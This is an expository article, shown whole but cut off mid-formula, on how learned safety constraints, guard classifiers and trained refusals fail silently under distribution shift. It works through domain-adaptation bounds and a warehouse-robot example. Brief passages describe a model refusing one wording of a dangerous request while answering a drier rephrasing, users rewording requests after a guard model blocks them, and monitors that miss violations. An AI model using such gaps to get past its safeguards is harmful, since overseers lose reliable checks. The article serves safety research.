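# When learned safety constraints stop holding after distribution shift without warning

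## What a learned safety prior is and when its failure is silent

A learned safety prior is anything a machine-learning system retains from training that its builders rely on to keep it from acting harmfully in a new environment. It can be a way of scoring danger, a cautious way of acting, a filter on proposed actions or a tendency to refuse certain requests. The system learns the prior in the source environments, and people then use the system in the target environments. When the two differ, the prior may stop preventing harm. The failure is silent if it doesn't affect anything the operators monitor.

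People build such priors because an agent that knows nothing about danger has to learn what is dangerous by causing harm. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) proposed letting the agent fail where failure does little harm, such as in simulation, at low speed, or with a human standing by. The agent then uses what it learned in settings where failure does serious harm, which works only if what it learned still applies there.

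In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot that carries pallets has learned to keep clear of people at a site where everyone wore an orange vest. Its owner then moves it to a second site, where some people wear no vest, a floor marking has a new meaning, and the floor by the loading doors is often wet.

### A phrase with no settled meaning

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before new evidence is observed. Some safety work uses the term in this sense. *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (2023) describes a controller that learns a distribution over its model's weights from historical data, then updates it while running. The safety result holds with a probability that the user chooses, but only if the true weights are close enough to the prior's mean. A very wide prior ensures that they are,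 but makes the analysis more conservative.

In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) use "safety prior" in a different sense, to mean a Q-function, which scores each action in each state by the total reward to expect from it. They take several tasks that an agent has already mastered, find the actions that were much worse than the best available one in all of them, and train a new Q-function on penalties for those actions. While the agent explores a later task, the algorithm usually rejects any action that scores below average on this function. They state that carrying the prior to another environment requires considerable overlap between the undesirable actions in the two.

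*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) defines a "safe policy prior" as a complete policy cautious enough to respect the safety limit under every model of the environment consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the policy is this cautious. If the real environment lies outside that set of models, the guarantee no longer holds.

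Language-model researchers use "prior" more loosely still. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "alignment priors" for tendencies that a model picks up from its pretraining text, and reports that differences between them persist through identical safety training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses "pretraining prior" for the behaviour a model reverts to where its safety training has gaps, which is close to the opposite of a safeguard.

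In the broad sense, a "safety prior" is anything a system learned earlier that somebody later relies on for safety. This usage loses much of the Bayesian meaning. Bayesian updating revises a prior when data contradict it, but a frozen filter or classifier has no such mechanism and will keep making the same mistake for as long as it runs.

### Five common forms

- A cost function gives each state and action a number, higher for more dangerous ones. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers it from expert demonstrations. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the algorithm finds the best policy under the constraints inferred so far, marks as forbidden the places where that policy goes and the experts never went, and repeats until the two agree.
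- A policy maps states to actions. An agent can learn it by imitating safe behaviour, or by practising safety alone: *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses a source task with no reward, so that the resulting policy carries only knowledge about safety.
- A shield checks proposed actions at run time and blocks or penalises those it predicts to be unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues train a network on failures in the source to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure later on, then rule out actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold.
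- A classifier labels things as safe or unsafe; one that does this for a language model's inputs, outputs or actions is a guard model. The Qwen Team, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), fine-tuned language models on over 1.19 million examples under a written safety policy, with other Qwen models voting on the labels that humans had not supplied.
- A trained refusal is a disposition of the language model itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two stages at OpenAI: the model first imitates example answers that reason from the safety policy, and reinforcement learning then rewards it, in the older version for refusing correctly and in the newer one for being helpful within the policy.

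The form of a learned safety prior affects whether it still holds after a shift. In small simulated gridworlds, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) compared constraints learned from demonstrations with a policy that imitates them. The two did equally well when only the task changed, but when the environment's dynamics changed, the imitating policy became unsafe and the learned constraints held up. This makes sense because a policy's actions are fitted to the physics of the environment it was learned in. "Brake 0.7 metres from a person" is right for one floor and one set of tyres, while "do not come within 0.3 metres of a person" leaves the agent to work out when to brake in the new conditions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also transferred learned constraints to agents with different bodies.

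But a cost function has a weakness too. If it recognises people by their vests, replanning will not protect people who aren't wearing one.

Transferring a safety prior can also help early in training and hurt later. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) moved a learned representation of safety from one simulated task to another without retraining it. The agent came within its safety limit sooner, but a representation trained from scratch on the second task eventually performed better because the unsafe states were in different places. Early results on a new task can therefore make a prior look like a better fit than it is.

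### What the constraint covers

Much research on safe control states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An agent moves through states *s* by taking actions *a*. Each step brings a reward *r* and a cost *c*, which stands for danger, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

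$$\text{where } s_0\sim\rho_0,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, *p* gives the probability of each next state after an action, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and *d* is the safety budget.

The expectation 𝔼 averages cost over many episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a budget above zero permits visits to states whose cost far exceeds the budget, as long as they are rare enough. Setting the budget at the lowest achievable cost prevents this and turns the limit into a hard constraint. But the average also runs over ρ₀ and *p*, which both come from the source during training, so even a hard constraint covers only the episodes that the source can produce.

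With the robot the arithmetic is short. Count each encounter with a person as one episode, with cost 1 if the robot comes closer than it may and 0 otherwise, and ignore the discount. The expected cost is then the violation rate, the share of encounters in which the robot breaks its constraint:

$$\text{violation rate}=P(\text{vest})\,v_{\text{vest}}+P(\text{no vest})\,v_{\text{no vest}},$$

where each *v* is the violation rate for that group of people. At the first site P(no vest) was zero. Training brought the first rate down to 0.001, within a budget of 0.002, and put no pressure whatever on the second, which could have come out as anything. Say it came out as 0.4. At the new site one person in twenty wears no vest, and the overall rate becomes 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.021. That is ten times the budget, from an unchanged policy that really did satisfy its constraint in training.

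Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) call such guarantees "distribution-dependent" in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They found that policies that kept simulated diabetes patients within safe limits in training often failed to do so for new patients.

Classifiers have the same problem, since training selects for low average loss over source examples. Their decision boundary depends directly on the mix of those examples. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples in the training set, the guard model became more permissive and relabelled some borderline cases from unsafe to safe.

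### Three kinds of shift

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) classifies differences between source and target by factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct label, here "safe" or "unsafe". Then *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) *p*(*x*), and either factor can change while the other stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or kind, but what counts as safe for a given input stays the same. The people without vests are an example. Driving at a person was unsafe at both sites, whatever the person wore. The robot learned "orange" instead of "person", and nothing at the first site could have separated the two.

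Refusal training can fail in much the same way. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model twice for the same technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model refused the slightly more suspicious wording and answered the drier one in full. The information was equally dangerous, but the drier request lacked the cue that training had tied to danger.

In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but what counts as safe for them changes. At the robot's first site, yellow hatching on the floor marked a robot-only lane where full speed was safe. At the second, it marks a pedestrian crossing, so the same camera image calls for a different action. Kouw and Loog give a medical example in which a prognosis system learns to predict "complications" and the definition of a complication later widens. The same problem can arise when a guard model moves to an operator with a different content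 policy. The Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", for material whose status depends on the application. Kouw and Loog note that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the target, because estimating *p*(*y* | *x*) requires inputs and labels observed together.

An agent that acts can also face dynamics shift, where the same action in the same state leads to different outcomes. In the constrained Markov decision process, this is a change in *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The wet floor causes such a shift by lengthening the robot's braking distance, which is roughly *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *v* is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between wheel and floor, and *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.34 metres to stop on a dry floor with μ = 0.6, and about 1.02 metres on a wet one with μ = 0.2. If it learned to brake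 0.7 metres from a person, it stops about a third of a metre away from them on the dry floor but hits them on the wet one.

A real move can bring several of these at once, as the robot's does. Kouw and Loog regard mixtures as the hardest setting, in which learning is often impossible unless source and target are related in a way that a method can exploit.

### Silent to which instruments

A failure is silent when the violation rate rises while the signals that operators monitor stay within their normal range. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on which signals they monitor. If the warehouse had logged braking distances, the effect of the wet floor would have shown up in the log on the first morning. Suppose instead that its operators monitor four signals: task performance, the model's confidence, the statistics of the model's inputs, and incidents that someone has labelled as violations.

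Task performance here means pallets per hour. Reward and cost are separate functions in a constrained Markov decision process, so they need not change together. Suppose the robot encounters people 200 times a day, ten of those times with someone not wearing a vest, and fails to slow down for four of the ten. Each lapse saves a few seconds, so throughput, if anything, rises by too little for anyone to notice. The robot that crosses the hatching at full speed is also on time, and a skid on the wet floor doesn't reduce throughput if the person jumps clear.

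Confidence scores don't reveal the failure with the vests either. The robot's detector reports an empty aisle with 99 per cent confidence because the aisle looks empty on the features it learned. With the hatching, the model identifies the marking correctly, so its confidence about what the marking looks like is justified, but the meaning it learned for that marking is out of date.

A common improvement is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found some evidence for this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained five agents on a platform game with pools of lava and tested them on new levels. The spread between the agents' value estimates helped to predict a fall one step ahead, but helped less at ten steps. A one-step warning can come too late, because an agent in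 this game cannot save itself in mid-air once it has jumped towards the lava. The test levels also came from the same distribution as the training levels, which is an easier problem than a shift. After a shift, all the models may make the same mistake. Five detectors trained only on people in orange vests may well agree that an aisle is empty when someone without a vest is standing in it.

Covariate shift changes the input statistics, but the change can be tiny. If people appear in one camera frame in fifty, and one person in twenty wears no vest, then about one frame in a thousand is of the new kind, and averages over a day of footage, mostly of shelving, will barely change. More sensitive tests exist, but no test of inputs alone can detect pure concept shift, because by definition the input distribution stays the same. The wet floor is an intermediate case, because a thin film of water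 may hardly alter the image, and the change that matters is how far the robot slides after it brakes.

The last of the four instruments, labelled incidents, is the only one that measures violations directly, but it is only as reliable as people's reporting. The missing vests alone raise violations from one every five days at the old site to about four a day at the new one. If staff report one near miss in fifty, the warehouse can expect its first report after about twelve days and about fifty violations, and a single report in that time would not look alarming.

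## What divergence bounds guarantee and what they leave out

Operators with no labelled incidents from the target can still use the error rate they measured in the source and as many unlabelled target inputs as they care to record. Domain adaptation theory studies what can be inferred from these, and its best-known result bounds the target error by a sum of three terms. Operators can measure the first, the source error, and roughly estimate the second, the divergence between source and target inputs. The third depends on target labels, which they don't have, and it is the important term after a concept shift.

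Most of this theory is about binary classifiers, so from here on the safety prior is a classifier that labels each input safe or unsafe, and each wrong label counts as one error. Shields and guard models fit that description well. A policy fits it less well because its actions affect which inputs come next, so errors can accumulate.

Guarantees for rare errors are expensive even without a shift. Kouw and Loog give the standard result for a classifier that training picks from |H| candidates using *n* independent labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error exceeds its error on those examples by no more than

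$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\Big(\log|\mathcal H|+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, reducing this margin to 0.1 percentage points takes about 8.8 million labelled examples. If the classifier makes no mistakes on them, a sharper version of the result needs only about 17,000. Both versions cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

### The bound and its derivation

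Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, let both the inputs and their correct labels differ between source and target. For every classifier *h* in the class H, meaning the set from which training chooses, they prove

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

On the left is the target error, and the first term on the right is the source error. The second term compares the two input distributions and ignores labels. Take any two classifiers from H and mark the inputs on which they give different answers. Those inputs have some probability in the source and some probability in the target. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between these probabilities that any pair of classifiers can produce:

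$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{D_S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{D_T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big| .$$

The last term is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

Call the classifier that reaches it *h*\*. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. If two functions give different answers on an input, any third function must differ from at least one of them there, since only two answers exist. So the rate at which *h* differs from the true labels is at most the rate at which *h* differs from *h*\* plus the rate at which *h*\* differs from the true labels. Writing ε(*h*, *h*\*) for the rate at which the two classifiers disagree,

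$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h)&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}\\
&=\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+\lambda .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line replaces disagreement in the target with disagreement in the source, which by definition adds at most half the divergence. The third line uses the triangle inequality again, this time in the source. No step depends on how the two environments are related, so the bound holds for any pair. It is loose for the same reason, since each step must allow for the worst case.

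An earlier theorem in the same paper uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (The paper doubles this number, but the discussion below does not.) Nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never affect a classifier in H. Half the HΔH-divergence is never larger than total variation and is often smaller.

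### Estimating the divergence without labels

The estimate comes from a discriminator, a second classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Its training data are equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from the two environments, each marked with its origin. The divergence on these samples is 2(1 − *e*), where *e* is the sum of the error rates on source inputs and on target inputs for the best discriminator in the class. If that discriminator does no better than chance, *e* = 1 and the divergence is 0. If it is right 52.5 per cent of the time, *e* = 0.95 and the divergence is 0.1. Half the divergence is added to the bound, so even this near-chance accuracy raises the bound by five percentage points.

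Sampling adds more. To pass from the samples to the true distributions, Ben-David and colleagues add a term

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where *m*′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each side and *d* is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their own linear classifiers, which used 1,600 word features, had *d* = 1,601. At that size the term falls to 0.05 only with about 420 million inputs from each environment, and to 0.001 with more than a trillion. They say outright that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers.

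The theorem needs an upper bound on the divergence, but a trained discriminator gives only a lower bound, because a better one may always exist. Computing an upper bound is intractable for linear classifiers. If an operator's discriminator cannot tell two warehouses apart, that is therefore only weak evidence that the warehouses are similar.

The divergence estimate is more useful as a rough guide than as a guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. The more distant the training reviews were from the clothing reviews, as estimated by a discriminator, the higher the error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound ruled out almost no error rate. The ranking is some reason to use a divergence to choose training data, but not to certify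 the result.

### The joint error

Computing λ requires the target error of *h*\*, and estimating that error requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that with enough labels to estimate it accurately, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed λ was negligible for the reviews because words of praise mean the same thing for a novel as for a deep fryer, so one classifier could probably label reviews of every product accurately. That assumption is sensible for reviews but often doubtful for safety labels, because content policies differ between operators and floor markings differ between warehouses.

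The robot from the first warehouse shows how the terms add up. Treat each encounter with a person as an input, and each violation as an error. At the second site one person in twenty wears no vest, and suppose that encounters with people in vests are just as they were. The total variation distance is then 0.05, and so is half the divergence if H contains two classifiers that differ only on people without vests. Take a source error of 0.1 per cent and a λ of 0.01. The bound is

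$$0.001+0.05+0.01=0.061,$$

or 6.1 per cent. The true violation rate was about 2.1 per cent, so the bound holds. But if the requirement is 0.1 per cent, it is useless. A robot that recognised people equally well with and without vests would have a target error of 0.1 per cent, and its bound would be the same 6.1 per cent. To certify 0.1 per cent with a source error of 0.05 per cent, the other two terms together would have to stay below 0.0005. Even with λ at zero, that means showing that no discriminator in the class can be right more than 50.025 per cent of the time.

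Suppose the source and target environments have identical inputs but opposite safety labels. A classifier that is perfect in the source has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The divergence is 0 because the inputs are identical. λ, the lowest sum of source and target errors that any one classifier can achieve, is 1, because a classifier that gets an input right in one environment gets it wrong in the other. The bound on target error is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which equals the actual error. Operators who leave out λ because they cannot measure it get a bound of 0 for a classifier that is always wrong. Flipping the classifier's answers would correct it, but operators would need knowledge of the target labels to know that.

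Most concept shifts reverse only some labels. When the input distributions match and each input has one correct label in each environment, λ is at least the share of inputs whose label has changed. If yellow hatching appears in 2% of camera frames and the correct label for those frames reverses, λ is at least 0.02 while the divergence stays at 0.

Many learning bounds share this difficulty. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists two dozen groups of bounds and marks sixteen as containing a term that nobody can estimate from the available data. The others have different requirements. For example, one requires the target to be a mixture of environments already in the training data.

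### Why rare harms make it worse

All these bounds add something to the source error, and for rare harms the addition swamps the quantity of interest. Fix a safety prior and consider the set of inputs on which it fails. Its violation rate is the probability of that set, and total variation limits how far the probability of any set can move:

$$\text{violation rate in target}\;\le\;\text{violation rate in source}+\text{total variation}.$$

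A distance of 0.01 is small by most standards, since even the best possible discriminator could tell the environments apart only 50.5 per cent of the time. But it allows the violation rate to rise from 0 to 1 per cent. This happens if the prior fails on one target input in a hundred, all of a kind that never occurred in the source. With 200 encounters a day, the robot would commit two violations a day instead of none.

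Average error also hides the mistakes that matter most. If one input in a thousand is dangerous, a classifier that labels everything safe meets a 0.1 per cent error requirement while missing every dangerous input. Even a small shift can cause this failure. Suppose a classifier catches every dangerous input in the source distribution, but in the target distribution a new kind of danger, which it always misses, replaces the old kind at the same frequency. The total variation between the two distributions is only 0.001, but the classifier now misses all the dangerous inputs.

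If one input in a thousand is dangerous, a bound on average error would have to be no higher than 0.01 per cent to guarantee that a classifier misses at most a tenth of the dangerous inputs. Applying the theorem to the dangerous inputs alone would make the error equal to the miss rate. But the divergence would then compare dangerous inputs in the source with dangerous inputs in the target, and identifying the dangerous inputs in the target requires labels.

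### Which assumptions are enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, no learner can do without λ, even if it uses the unlabelled target inputs during training and not just to estimate a divergence. The learner receives any finite number of labelled examples from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. The paper considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ. Covariate shift together with either a small divergence or a small λ is not enough. For either pair, there are environments that satisfy both assumptions and in which, for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives the learner a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

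In one of their examples, transfer fails completely even though the inputs look alike and the labels are consistent. The example places 2,000 points on a line, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. The correct label is 1 for every target point and 0 for every source point. The class H contains only thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some position and 0 from there on.

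Covariate shift holds, because no point occurs in both environments and so no point has two labels. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains at most one more point of one kind than of the other, so half the divergence is only 0.001. A threshold at the far left labels every point 0, which is correct on every source point and wrong on every target point. No other threshold does much better, and λ, the lowest error any threshold achieves when summed over source and target, is 0.999. Packing the points more densely brings the divergence as close to 0 as one likes.

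Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the phenomenon does not depend on keeping the two sets of points apart, because it would persist if each point had a very small probability under the other distribution.

The robot illustrates the other pair, covariate shift and a small λ, without a small divergence. If it is sent to a site where nobody wears a vest, covariate shift holds, and λ can be 0 because a detector that recognised people would be right at both sites. But the first site's labels fit both "person" and "orange", and unlabelled pictures from the second site do not show which is correct.

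Under the bound, a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, without also assuming covariate shift. No other pair of these three conditions is enough, so the guarantee depends on λ, which operators cannot check.

Real safety labels do not alternate from point to point, and a natural reply is to assume that similar inputs mostly have the same label. This helps less than one would expect. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, studied cases so favourable that a single labelled target example would settle the matter. The divergence is 0, every kind of target input is at least half as common in the source, and the target's correct label is the same throughout. The number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. As Redko and colleagues state the result for smooth labels over *k* input features, with *L* limiting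 how quickly the label can change, a learner that fails with probability at most δ and otherwise has an error of at most ε needs at least

$$\sqrt{(L+1)^{k}\,\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)}$$

examples from source and target combined. With *L* = 3, ε + δ = 0.1 and 20 features, that is close to a million; with 40 features it is about a trillion. A camera image has many more.

These theorems cover the worst case, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice, for animals as well as machines. When it does, the environments must be related in some helpful way that the three assumptions do not capture. The theorems also assume that the learner has to predict every time, and a learner that may refuse is in a better position.

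### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift there is a way to avoid adding a divergence at all. If only the frequencies of inputs change, operators can take the errors they recorded in the source and recount them at target frequencies. The importance weight *w*(*x*) of an input is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, give the identity behind the method, where ℓ is the loss, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise:

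$$\mathbb E_{T}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]=\mathbb E_{S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

This is exact and contains no λ. It also gives a guarantee suited to rare harms, because the shift multiplies the source error instead of adding to it. If no input becomes more than twice as frequent, a source error of 0.1 per cent can become at most 0.2 per cent. Redko and colleagues report a milder version, based on the Rényi divergence, which replaces the largest weight with an average. In its simplest form, the target error is at most the square root of the product of the source error and the average weight of a target input. With an average weight of 2, the square root raises the bound for a source error of 0.1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

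The method needs overlapping support: whatever occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Everyone at the first warehouse wore a vest, so the weight of a person without one is 0.05 divided by 0, and there are no recorded encounters with such people to reweight.

Suppose instead that one person in a thousand there had worn no vest. Their weight is then 50, and that of everyone else about 0.95. From 10,000 recorded encounters, the operators would have about ten with people in ordinary clothes. If four of those ten were violations, the group would contribute 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 percentage points to the estimate. If by chance it had been two, the contribution would be 1 point. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

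$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\operatorname{Var}(w)},$$

which here is about 2,900 out of 10,000. Even that is flattering, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from ten encounters.

The problem gets worse and harder to detect as the overlap shrinks. If one person in a million had worn no vest, the true weight for such a person would be 50,000 and the effective sample size would be about 4. But a sample of 10,000 encounters would have only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. Without one, all the weights would be equal, and the effective sample size calculated from them would be the full 10,000. The one remaining clue would be that the weights average 0.95 instead of 1, and the common practice of rescaling weights to a fixed total removes it.

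Weighting can also do harm when covariate shift does not quite hold. Redko and colleagues describe a pair of tasks from the impossibility paper that shows this. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier is again a threshold that answers 1 to its left and 0 to its right. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only on the last tenth of the source. If the target has the same labels as the source, that threshold is wrong on every target input, and weighting removes all of these errors by moving the threshold to 1.

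If those target inputs are labelled 0 instead, the unweighted threshold is right on all of them and the weighted one is wrong on all of them. (The survey prints 1 here, but its error rates require 0.) Both tasks have the same labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, so no learner can tell them apart.

The identity also assumes known weights. In practice, practitioners must estimate them from samples, and Redko and colleagues conclude that a useful approximation of the ratio requires prohibitively large samples.

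Chen and colleagues were interested in shifts that a classifier brings about itself. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, and spends the savings on paying off the debt. Users who reword a request after a guard model blocks it cause a similar shift. The three-term bound still applies, but they also prove one in the opposite direction, which is more use as a warning. The larger of the source and target errors is at least

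$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|\text{change in the share that is unsafe}\big|-\big|\text{change in the share that the classifier labels unsafe}\big|\Big).$$

If unsafe requests rise from 1 to 5 per cent of traffic while the guard model still blocks 1 per cent, its error is at least 2 per cent in one of the two environments. If its error in the source environment is known to be below 2 per cent, its error in the target environment must be at least 2 per cent. This inference requires an outside estimate of how common unsafe requests have become, but no labels for individual requests.

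### What later bounds assume instead

The bound has had a large influence on training methods because it suggests learning features that make source and target inputs look alike while keeping the source error low, which shrinks the first two terms. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which both terms are small but the target error is still high.

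For example, suppose the source has inputs A (safe) and B (unsafe), equally often, and the target has C (unsafe) and D (safe), equally often. A classifier that works on the raw inputs can get all four right. Now suppose the learned features map A and C to one value and B and D to another. The source and target then have identical feature distributions, but a classifier with zero source error gets every target input wrong. Training removed the divergence but raised λ, which nobody was measuring, from 0 on the raw inputs to 1 on the learned features.

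Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) removed the slack by replacing the inequality with an equation. The target error equals the source error, plus a term for how labels differ between environments given the same learned features, plus a term for how the features shift. But the label term has the same practical drawback as λ.

Other work keeps the overall shape and measures the shift differently. An f-divergence takes the average, over source inputs, of a convex function of the importance weight. With the function *w* log *w* this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, use a version that counts only the differences that show up as disagreement between the classifier at hand and others in its class. For the KL case they prove

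$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}+\lambda .$$

For a new, rare kind of input, this bound can be looser than the older one. In the warehouse example, where one person in a thousand wore no vest in the source data, the KL divergence of target from source is about 0.15 and the middle term is 0.54, compared with 0.049 for half the HΔH-divergence. If everyone in the source data had worn a vest, the KL divergence would be infinite.

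Wang and Mao remove the square root by comparing *h* only with classifiers that also have low source error. In the best case, where all of those classifiers give nearly the same answers in the source, the middle term becomes 0.79 times the KL divergence. With a divergence of 0.001, it adds 0.08 percentage points instead of the 4.5 it would add with the square root. But this changes the assumption about λ, because a classifier that is good in both environments must now exist among those with low source error. The smaller that set is, the less likely it is to contain one.

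They also show that λ can be replaced by the smaller of two errors, that of the source's true labelling rule in the target and that of the target's rule in the source. Under pure covariate shift this term is 0, however limited the class of classifiers, but whether the shift is pure again depends on the labels.

In Wang and Mao's experiments on Office-Home, a set of 15,500 pictures in four styles, a standard image network trained on one style and tested on another averaged 46.1 per cent accuracy. An early method that grew out of the HΔH-divergence reached 57.6 per cent, and the best of Wang and Mao's methods reached 70.2 per cent. Shrinking a divergence helps on average, but the best method still gets about three pictures in ten wrong, which is far from meeting any safety requirement.

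A further family of bounds puts disagreement between classifiers in the place of λ. Redko and colleagues describe one that uses the discrepancy distance. For two-answer classifiers this distance equals half the HΔH-divergence, so the measure of shift is the same, but the last term becomes

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T^*)+\varepsilon_S(h_T^*,h_S^*),$$

the target error of the best target classifier plus the rate at which the best source classifier and the best target classifier disagree on source inputs. The assumption is that training in either environment would have led to much the same rule. For the missing vests the second part is 0: a vest detector and a person detector give the same answers at the first site, and the divergence carries all the bad news. For the reversed labels it is 1.

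The survey also covers bounds that average the disagreement over many pairs of classifiers instead of taking the worst pair. The average is easier to estimate than the worst case and never larger, but it provides little information if every classifier has learned the same misleading cue. According to the survey's table, these bounds also still contain a term that nobody can estimate.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of source and target examples, and calculated when the source examples stop being useful. For their 1,601-dimensional class and a total divergence of 0.715, figures close to those in their experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 labelled target examples. Above that number, their bound is lowest when training ignores the source data, however much of it there is.

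## How changed dynamics raise the cost of a safe policy

The bounds so far treat each input separately. With a policy, a small change in dynamics can take the agent somewhere it never went in training, and every later step follows from there. If the source and target differ only in their dynamics, and only slightly, the simulation lemma limits how much a fixed policy's expected cost can rise. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma for rewards in 2002, in work on exploration, but it applies equally to costs.

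### The simulation lemma for cost

Let the cost of a step lie between 0 and *C*. Write *V*ₛ(*s*) for the expected discounted cost from state *s* onwards in the source, and *V*ₜ(*s*) for the same quantity in the target. Suppose that for every state and action, the source and target probabilities of the next state differ by at most δ in total variation. Let *P*ₛ and *P*ₜ be those probabilities under the agent's policy. The current step costs the same in both environments, so it cancels when one subtracts the two expected costs:

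$$V_T(s)-V_S(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_T(s'\mid s)\big[V_T(s')-V_S(s')\big]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P_T(s'\mid s)-P_S(s'\mid s)\big]V_S(s').$$

The sum on the left of the plus sign is an average of later gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest gap over all states, *G*. The sum on the right compares two averages of *V*ₛ. Since *V*ₛ lies between 0 and *C*/(1−γ), the cost of paying *C* at every step for ever, moving a share δ of the probability changes its average by at most δ*C*/(1−γ). Therefore

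$$G\le\gamma G+\frac{\gamma\,C\,\delta}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad G\le\frac{\gamma\,C\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, *C* = 1 and δ = 0.001, the expected cost can rise by up to 9.9. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps. At each step, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a state it would not have reached in the source, which can add up to 100 to the later cost. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 10.

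The real worst case is slightly milder. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets a fresh share δ of the probability go astray at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. They track instead how much of the probability the two environments still share, which after *t* steps is at least (1−δ)ᵗ. For costs, their result becomes

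$$G\le\frac{\gamma\,C\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)},$$

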